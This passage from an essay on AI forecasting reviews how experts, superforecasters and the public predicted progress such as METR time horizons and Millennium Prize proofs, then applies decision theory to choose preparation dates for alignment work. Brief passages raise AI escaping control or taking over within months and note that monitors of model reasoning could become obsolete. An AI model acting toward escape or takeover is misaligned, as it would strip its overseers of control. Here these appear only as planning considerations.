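When the survey that collected the time-horizon forecasts opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon METR had published was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Measured in doublings, the increase from 1.5 hours was almost 90% of the growth the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

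Some of this was another error about the starting level, since Mythos existed before METR published its estimate. The panel's longer forecasts also look slow. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. If the horizon doubles every seven months from 3.1 hours in May 2026, it will reach eight hours in early 2027.

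### The odds on a Millennium Prize Problem

In August and September 2025, LEAP surveyed 277 experts on the probability that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median forecasts of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public largely agreed with the experts. The experts' individual forecasts varied widely, with the middle half of their answers for 2040 ranging from 30% to 81%.

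Panellists who gave high odds often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within 18 months. Those who gave low odds pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. At that rate, the chance that anyone solves another is about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The median expert gave AI almost exactly these odds for 2027 and 2030.

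OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem on 8 September 2026. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company set about 10,000 AI agents to work on 28 August and had the answer within 88 hours. Hassabis's estimate was about two months too early, and he named the wrong company. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on it and announced the next day that every step was valid, a result also reported in The Innovation Insights' *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026).

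Under the terms in Murphy and colleagues, LEAP's question resolves "yes" only if the Clay Institute credibly reports that AI found a solution, or that people found one and testify to substantial help from AI. Help counts as substantial if most of a panel of five specialists agree that AI's contribution is original, important and probably impossible without AI. If there is no such report by a given deadline, the answer for that deadline is "no", even if a proof exists.

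The question asks only for a report that a solution exists, so the Clay Institute does not have to award the prize for the answer to be "yes". Many panellists thought "yes" was almost impossible by 2027 or 2030 because the institute's rules require at least two years between publication and an award. They seem to have forecast a harder event than the one the question asked about.

The specialists could still disagree about AI's role. Williams mentions a rival 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who did not use AI. If that proof is correct, someone could argue that people would have solved the problem anyway, although Alpöge's proof is separate. For Navier-Stokes, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. That fits "substantially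 assist", and one qualifying problem is enough.

If the answer is "yes" for all three deadlines, the median expert's Brier scores will be 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.54. That is poor, but it is one event to which they gave a 10% chance, and such events should happen one time in ten. The stronger evidence is that other groups erred in the same direction:

| Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
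|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | AI can solve a problem of this kind | Median about 2050 |
| LEAP experts, mid-2025 | AI solves one or substantially helps | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Metaculus, late 2025 | Anyone solves the next one | Median September 2031 |
| Metaculus, late 2025 | Anyone proves or disproves the Riemann hypothesis | Median December 2059 |
| LEAP superforecasters, autumn 2026 | Another falls by the end of 2026 | 10% |

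The two dates for late 2025 come from small Metaculus crowds of 61 and 21 people. The forecast in the last row was made after OpenAI's success with Navier-Stokes, when the superforecasters already knew what AI could do. Williams adds that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that prediction markets also gave it low odds.

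A stricter question on the same subject remains open. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In mid-2026 the median of its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Neither of the year's proofs clearly meets those terms, so this forecast may turn out much better than the others even though it concerns the same mathematics.

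### Who came closest in 2025 and 2026

Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress in the 18 months to October 2026 more than AI experts had. The public had also expected much too little progress. Leaders of AI companies were usually the only group to expect too much, though not by a lot. Todd suggests that what they predicted for six months ahead tended to arrive in six to 18 months, a pace factor of between 33% and 100%. His own projections for the end of 2026, which he had presented as a continuation of existing trends, were too slow.

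This ranking comes from one period in which AI progressed unusually fast, so it favours forecasters who habitually expect the most progress. In the 2022 tournament, the group that expected more progress was more accurate on AI benchmarks but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture.

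## Whose forecasts to use in alignment planning

People who plan alignment work need forecasts that lead to good decisions, and the usual accuracy scores can be a poor guide to which forecasts do. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why firms buy professional economic forecasts when a naive rule often has about the same average error. They compared forecasts by the profits users could have made from them, and found that profits were only very weakly related to measures such as mean squared error.

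The forecasts were of interest rates on Treasury bills, which are short-term American government debt. Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, note that larger errors often went with larger profits, the opposite of what one would expect. Directional accuracy, however, was significantly correlated with profit. This makes sense for traders, who buy if they expect a rise of any size. Leitch and Tanner's follow-up, *Professional economic forecasts* (1995), found that professional forecasts of national output predicted direction better than cheap alternatives did, even though earlier studies had found little difference in their errors.

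Dorfman and McIntosh ran a similar test with three sources of hog-price forecasts. Each quarter, a simulated trader followed whichever source had done best over the previous year. Choosing by lowest mean squared error earned an average of $341 a quarter, while choosing by highest profit earned $669. Profits had a standard deviation of at least $2,000 a quarter, so 64 quarters are too few to be sure of this ranking, but it agrees with Leitch and Tanner's.

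A good hit rate is not enough either. In Dorfman and McIntosh's simulations for 1988, a trader had to predict the direction of the daily price change correctly about 57% of the time to break even on corn, but only about 53% of the time on soybeans, where the price moved more and each correct prediction earned more.

### Starting from the decision

Granger and Pesaran argue in *Economic and statistical measures of forecast accuracy* (2000) that forecast evaluation should be tied more closely to the decisions people make. Their simplest case has two possible states of the world and two possible actions. Suppose a company can pay C each year for a safeguard against an accident that would otherwise cost L. The safeguard is worth buying in any year when the chance of an accident is above C/L.

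Now suppose the company buys it only when a forecaster gives a warning. Let H be the share of accident years that the forecaster warns about, F the share of other years with a false alarm, and π the share of all years that have an accident. If C equals πL, the company would otherwise be indifferent between always and never buying the safeguard, and the warnings save it an average of

π(1 − π)L × (H − F)

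a year. Meteorologists call H − F the Kuipers score. It equals the Henriksson-Merton sum minus 1, so Ada, whose sum was 1.38, has a score of 0.38. If accidents cost $100 million and happen in one year out of ten, warnings as good as hers save about $3.4 million a year. But if the safeguard costs $50 million a year instead of $10 million, following her warnings is worse than never buying it. The same forecaster can therefore be valuable to one planner and useless to another.

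In *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts* (2011), Blaskowitz and Herwartz also consider size, giving a correct call more credit when the change that follows is large. By this measure, an AI forecaster who foresaw the one year in which progress tripled would get more credit than one who correctly called several uneventful years.

### The date to be ready by

For alignment, a common decision is when to have a defence ready. Suppose a danger will arrive on an unknown date. Each year that the defence is late costs c_l, and each year that it is early costs c_e. Let F(r) now be the probability that the danger arrives by date r. Postponing the target date r slightly adds to the lateness if the danger has already arrived by then, and reduces the earliness if it hasn't. The expected cost therefore changes, per year of postponement, by

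c_l × F(r) − c_e × (1 − F(r))

As long as this is negative, it pays to postpone. The best date is where it reaches zero:

F(r) = c_e / (c_e + c_l)

If being ready a year too late is nine times as bad as being ready a year too early, the planner should aim for the date by which there is a 10% chance that the danger has arrived. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order stock before knowing demand. *Neural Multi-Quantile Forecasting for Optimal Inventory Management* (2021) applies it to inventories, and *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) derives the same kind of rule for people who choose how much protection to buy.

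The probability a forecast gives to early dates can matter much more than its median. In an invented example, two forecasters both use log-normal distributions for the wait, but the one with the later median is much less certain. The logarithm of the wait has a standard deviation of 1.3 in that forecast and 0.8 in the other.

| Cost of a year late, relative to a year early | Percentile to plan for | Forecaster with a 10-year median | Forecaster with a 20-year median |
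|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50th | 10 years | 20 years |
| 4 times | 20th | 5.1 years | 6.7 years |
| 9 times | 10th | 3.6 years | 3.8 years |
| 19 times | 5th | 2.7 years | 2.4 years |

The two forecasters give nearly the same planning date at nine to one, but at 19 to one the forecaster with the later median gives the earlier date.

Planners should therefore score the quantile they intend to use. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) notes that the literature generally recommends the quantile loss (also called the pinball loss). LEAP uses this rule for its panel. For a 10th-percentile date, the penalty is 0.1 for each year the event comes after the date and 0.9 for each year it comes before. This penalty equals the planner's own loss, up to a constant.

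Scoring forecasters by their medians can pick the wrong one for a planner who relies on 10% dates. Suppose Eve gives a 10% date of 2028 and a median of 2040, Finn gives 2034 and 2037, and the event comes in 2031. Finn's median is closer, off by six years to Eve's nine. But a planner who used Finn's 10% date would be three years late, with a penalty of 2.7, while one who used Eve's would be three years early, with a penalty of 0.3.

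One event is weak evidence about the accuracy of an early quantile, though. Even if forecasters' 10% dates are correct, there is a 35% chance that ten independent events will all come after those dates. If the true chance of each event by its date were 30%, the chance of this would be only 3%, so a judge needs at least ten events to notice even a large error.

The rule also assumes that every year of lateness does the same harm. If being late at all is a disaster with a fixed harm K, the planner should be ready before the yearly chance of arrival, given that the danger hasn't arrived yet, rises above c_e/K. If the disaster is as harmful as 50 years of early readiness, that threshold is 2% a year, so someone who already puts the yearly chance at 3% should try to be ready now.

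### What it costs to prepare too early

Preparing early can waste work. A team might work for years on a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, and the next generation of models might then reason without writing anything down. Money spent this year also can't fund research in five years, when there may be better models to study and better tools. These losses are part of c_e, and they are larger for work that depends on the details of current systems than for training researchers or writing emergency plans.

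Planners can also lose people's trust. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website whose address alludes to the boy who cried wolf, lists forecasts from Simon and Newell's chess prediction onwards and classifies each as "falsified" or "open". It has no category for forecasts that came true, so it can't be used to measure accuracy, but it shows how missed dates become a reason to ignore the next warning.

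Planning for a 10% date makes apparent false alarms very likely. If a planner prepares for five unrelated dangers by their 10% dates, there is a 59% chance that none will have arrived by its date. The planner should publish the probability and the cost ratio together with the date. Otherwise people will take "we should be ready by 2028" to mean "this will happen by 2028".

The loss from acting early also depends on the action. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause in frontier AI development, partly because of their November forecast. A pause costs far more per year than a research grant. If pausing late is three times as bad as pausing early, the planner should use the 25th percentile for the pause, even if the 5th percentile is right for the grant. People who think a late pause would be fatal will use a much higher ratio, so some arguments about dates are really about how bad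 it would be to act too early or too late.

### Whether short-run skill carries over

Most forecasts that matter for alignment are unresolved, so planners have to judge forecasters by their records on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament allows a partial test of whether this works. The institute divided participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared their forecasts of catastrophes by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and views on long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

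So a planner can't use these scores to choose between people who think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe and people who don't. But nobody yet knows whose risk estimates are right, so the result doesn't show that skill fades over long periods. Luck also had a large effect on the scores. If only a fifth of their variation came from skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.13, which is not significant among 169 people. The questions that resolve in 2030 will show whether people who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight.

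In the survey about 2025, people with short and long timelines scored about equally well, but the comparison was narrow. Epoch AI reports that 90% of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040, so most of the "long" timelines were only in the 2030s.

Epoch AI explains why forecasting questions about benchmarks may never settle the argument over when AGI will arrive. Eli Lifland expects AGI fairly soon, while Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher who co-founded Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. An important difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress towards AGI, so if both correctly forecast next year's scores, neither has reason to change their mind.

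Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that benchmarks are a fundamentally flawed way to anticipate automation, even when hundreds of experts have helped make the tasks realistic. Similarly, the survey respondents' skill at forecasting benchmark scores did not carry over to revenue, which they forecast much less accurately in the same year.

### What the Olympiad bet was worth

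A surprising forecasting success is usually weaker evidence than it seems. In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano looked for a prediction they disagreed about. Yudkowsky has long argued that AI could become dangerously capable in a sudden leap, while Christiano, an alignment researcher, expected more continuous progress. They settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025.

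In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance of an AI winning gold and, after some discussion, took Yudkowsky's "at least 16%" as exactly 16%. A gold medal would therefore favour Yudkowsky by 16 to 8, or 2 to 1, which is one bit of evidence. If no AI won gold, the result would favour Christiano by 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1, about an eighth of a bit.

Christiano had also mentioned a figure of 4%, which would have doubled the ratio if it had applied to the medal bet. According to a copy of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he gave that figure before looking at actual problems and medal thresholds. He separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four Olympiads.

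In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano accepted that he had lost the bet. If the bet was a fair test of their views, an observer who had trusted both men equally should now be 67% confident in Yudkowsky's view and 33% in Christiano's. Christiano doubted that it was a fair test. Each had thought about the question for only a few hours, and neither had worked in that field. He also said the bet had little to do with their disagreements about whether trends continue and whether progress is continuous.

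Luck in the choice of problems also affected the result. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder. With slightly different problems, the same models could have missed gold or won it more convincingly.

A commenter who had given 30% gained almost as much on Yudkowsky (30% to 16%) as Yudkowsky gained on Christiano. The commenter had no elaborate theory and explained the number as "just an intuition that it will be easier than most think".

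If Yudkowsky's 16% was the right probability, a bet like this one would provide only about 0.05 bits of evidence in his favour on average, because he would usually lose a little and occasionally gain a lot. He would need almost 90 independent bets to expect odds of 20 to 1 in his favour. Christiano wrote that a larger portfolio of bets would be better, but he and Yudkowsky could not find other clear disagreements that would resolve in time.

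### Four worldviews on equal terms

Because a single result provides so little evidence, a planner has to compare whole records. The table compares four worldviews that people often use to plan for AI, using the same questions for each.

| Worldview | Direction so far | Timing so far | Main untested claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research, and a rapid takeoff follows | Right that AI would speed up research | Mostly somewhat early, but late on the research speed-up | Faster research soon produces superintelligence |
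| Existing trends continue | Right | Often too late, especially when based on the pace before 2024 | A given score means AI can do a given job |
| AI spreads slowly through the economy | Right about jobs and GDP, wrong about slowing revenue | Too late on revenue, too early to tell on automation | Adoption or a lack of data holds AI back for decades |
| Scaling up current methods is not enough | Wrong that progress would soon stall | Some "never" claims failed within a year or two | General intelligence needs a different kind of system |

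The rapid-takeoff view gained the most support in 2026, but less than METR's estimate of a doubled pace might suggest. Lifland and colleagues had underestimated the speed-up, so it favours their model only over rivals that gave it an even lower probability. METR also warns that much of the evidence it saw has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at METR and Anthropic are unsure how to combine it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is some evidence for a rapid takeoff, though a bottleneck might appear only after more of the work is automated.

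Tadepalli's objection seems to be the best. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may automate AI research, but doubt that this would quickly produce AI that beats top experts at everything, because data from other fields may be slow to collect. METR's report has no evidence on that step. Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind has caught up on public benchmarks, although its internal models were thought to be weaker than its rivals'. This would be surprising if a lead in automated research already decided which company wins.

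A more practical difficulty with trend extrapolation is choosing the trend. Redwood Research calculated in August 2025 that METR's time horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days so far in 2025. Growth from a two-hour horizon to a working month takes 3.7 years at the slowest of these rates and 2.4 years at the fastest. Todd was unsure in early 2025 whether the faster pace would last, so he put many of his forecasts halfway between the faster and slower trends. He expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

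A planner who extrapolates time horizons also doesn't know what level to wait for. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge it is unclear what time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, which is closer to what they want to predict but harder to measure.

The best-known case for slow diffusion is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and institutions take time to adapt. As they would expect, AI had no large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026. But Todd and most other forecasters expected the same, so this is weak evidence for slow diffusion in particular. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026)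 cites findings that AI was still failing at over 95% of remote freelance projects. As evidence against slow diffusion, Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% or so that most forecasters had expected.

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, reaches similar dates by different reasoning. He expects explosive economic growth eventually, but only after AI has automated much of the economy. He estimates wages for the world's remote work at about $20 trillion a year, and calculates that Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if its growth rate held. Since fast growth usually slows, as it did for internet companies after 2000, he chooses a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work.

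AI companies' revenue growth has not slowed so far. Revenue rose from about $30 billion at the end of 2025 to about $100 billion by July 2026, even though the second figure excludes xAI. Erdil extrapolated a different series, but this one can show how much depends on his assumption that growth will slow. If revenue doubled every five months from $100 billion, it would reach $20 trillion in 2029. If the growth rate instead fell by 30% with each doubling, as in Erdil's preferred forecast, revenue would reach that level in about 2040. A year and a half of fast growth has therefore moved his date by only about five years, and most of the disagreement is about a slowdown that could still come.

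Even planners who accept Erdil's forecast should prepare fairly early. He gave remote work a 30% chance of full automation within ten years. Based on his numbers, the chance reaches 10% in 2028 if the probability per year is constant, or in early 2031 if it starts at zero and rises steadily. A planner who thinks being late is nine times as bad as being early should be ready by the 10% date.

People who doubt scaling have the worst record on direction. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make great progress in mathematics, Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy". By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. But the claim that language models can't become generally intelligent without new ideas could be true even if progress doesn't stall early. The sceptics' forecasts for 2029 and 2030 are better tests of that claim,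 and a planner should give it some weight until then.

### Agreement that counts only once

When many forecasters move together, their shifts may not be separate confirmation. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks 15 forecasters, including Kokotajlo, Cotra, Erdil and the Metaculus crowd. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025 several moved them later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

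The 15 forecasters were all reacting to the same few models and charts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the average of their forecasts is only about as informative as 1.4 independent forecasts. The same thing happened in November, when METR published its report on Anthropic. Within two weeks, Lifland and colleagues and several others whom Mowshowitz lists had shortened their timelines. Christiano now thinks that AIs could take over within six to 12 months. These people have thought hard about the subject, but to the extent that they relied on METR's report, a planner should count it only once.

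A whole profession can also make the same mistake. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major unsolved problem in mathematics, according to Todd. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem less than two years later. The large sample averaged out individual errors, but not the shared assumption that this kind of insight was far away.

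A good forecasting record can also come from luck. If 100 people each make five yes/no predictions by tossing a coin, about three can be expected to get all five right, and there is a 96% chance that at least one will. If journalists then interview only those three, those three will look prescient. Five correct calls out of five would be fairly good evidence of skill for a forecaster whom the planner had picked beforehand, because the chance of doing that by luck is only 3%. A forecaster picked from 100 because of their record would need 12 out of 12 to meet the same standard.

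Lists of famous predictions can mislead in either direction, depending on which predictions they include. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs what it calls the loudest predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five and counted one as a hit, the Olympiad gold medal. The four misses, which include Hinton's prediction about radiologists and a forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, all predicted too much too soon. A list of AI researchers' predictions about mathematics would have given the opposite impression, that forecasters expect too little progress.

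### Choosing weights by type of question

A forecaster may deserve different weights on different questions. In 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research predicted that by the end of the year AI would have time horizons of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy to check. But he gave less than a 30% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. A planner who knew only one of these forecasts might think him extremely bullish or fairly cautious, depending on which one.

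The record suggests roughly these starting points:

| Question | Forecasters to rely on most | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, mathematics and easily checked software | AI experts and recent trends | Allow for faster progress than they expect |
| Speed-up of AI research | People with access to company data, along with their critics | Keep a wide range, since estimates differ severalfold |
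| Jobs, robots and adoption | Economists, adoption data and past technologies | Allow for delays, but track revenue separately |
| Government decisions | The median of a varied panel | Give subject specialists little extra weight |
| Whether advanced AI escapes control | Nobody has a relevant record | Judge the arguments and use several views |

These are judgements based on a few correlated episodes, so no group's weight should be close to zero or 100%. Within each row, a planner can sensibly start with equal weights and adjust them using likelihood ratios about as large as those from the Olympiad bet. The adjustment for benchmarks is the most likely to become outdated, because it comes mostly from a few years in which AI progress sped up.

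To combine forecasts, the planner should average the probabilities for each date, not the dates themselves. Suppose three worldviews give these chances that AI will be able to do nearly all expert intellectual work:

| View | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid takeoff | 50% | 85% |
| Continued trends | 5% | 30% |
| Slow progress | 1% | 6% |

The 50% is the middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues give for a similar milestone, and the other figures are invented. If the planner gives the rapid-takeoff view a weight of 20% and splits the rest equally, the combined chance is about 12% by the end of 2027 and 31% by the end of 2030. The combined chance reaches 10% in late 2027. Halving the weight on rapid takeoff moves that date to mid-2028, and dropping the view moves it to about mid-2029.

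A planner who has to be ready by the 10% date therefore doesn't need to believe in a rapid takeoff to prepare for one. Planning for that date also gives a lot of influence to anyone who states a high probability for an early date, with or without good reasons. Planners can guard against this by reducing that forecaster's weight when the date passes without the event. In this example, if AI can't do the work by the end of 2027, the weight on the rapid-takeoff view should fall from 20% to about 11%.
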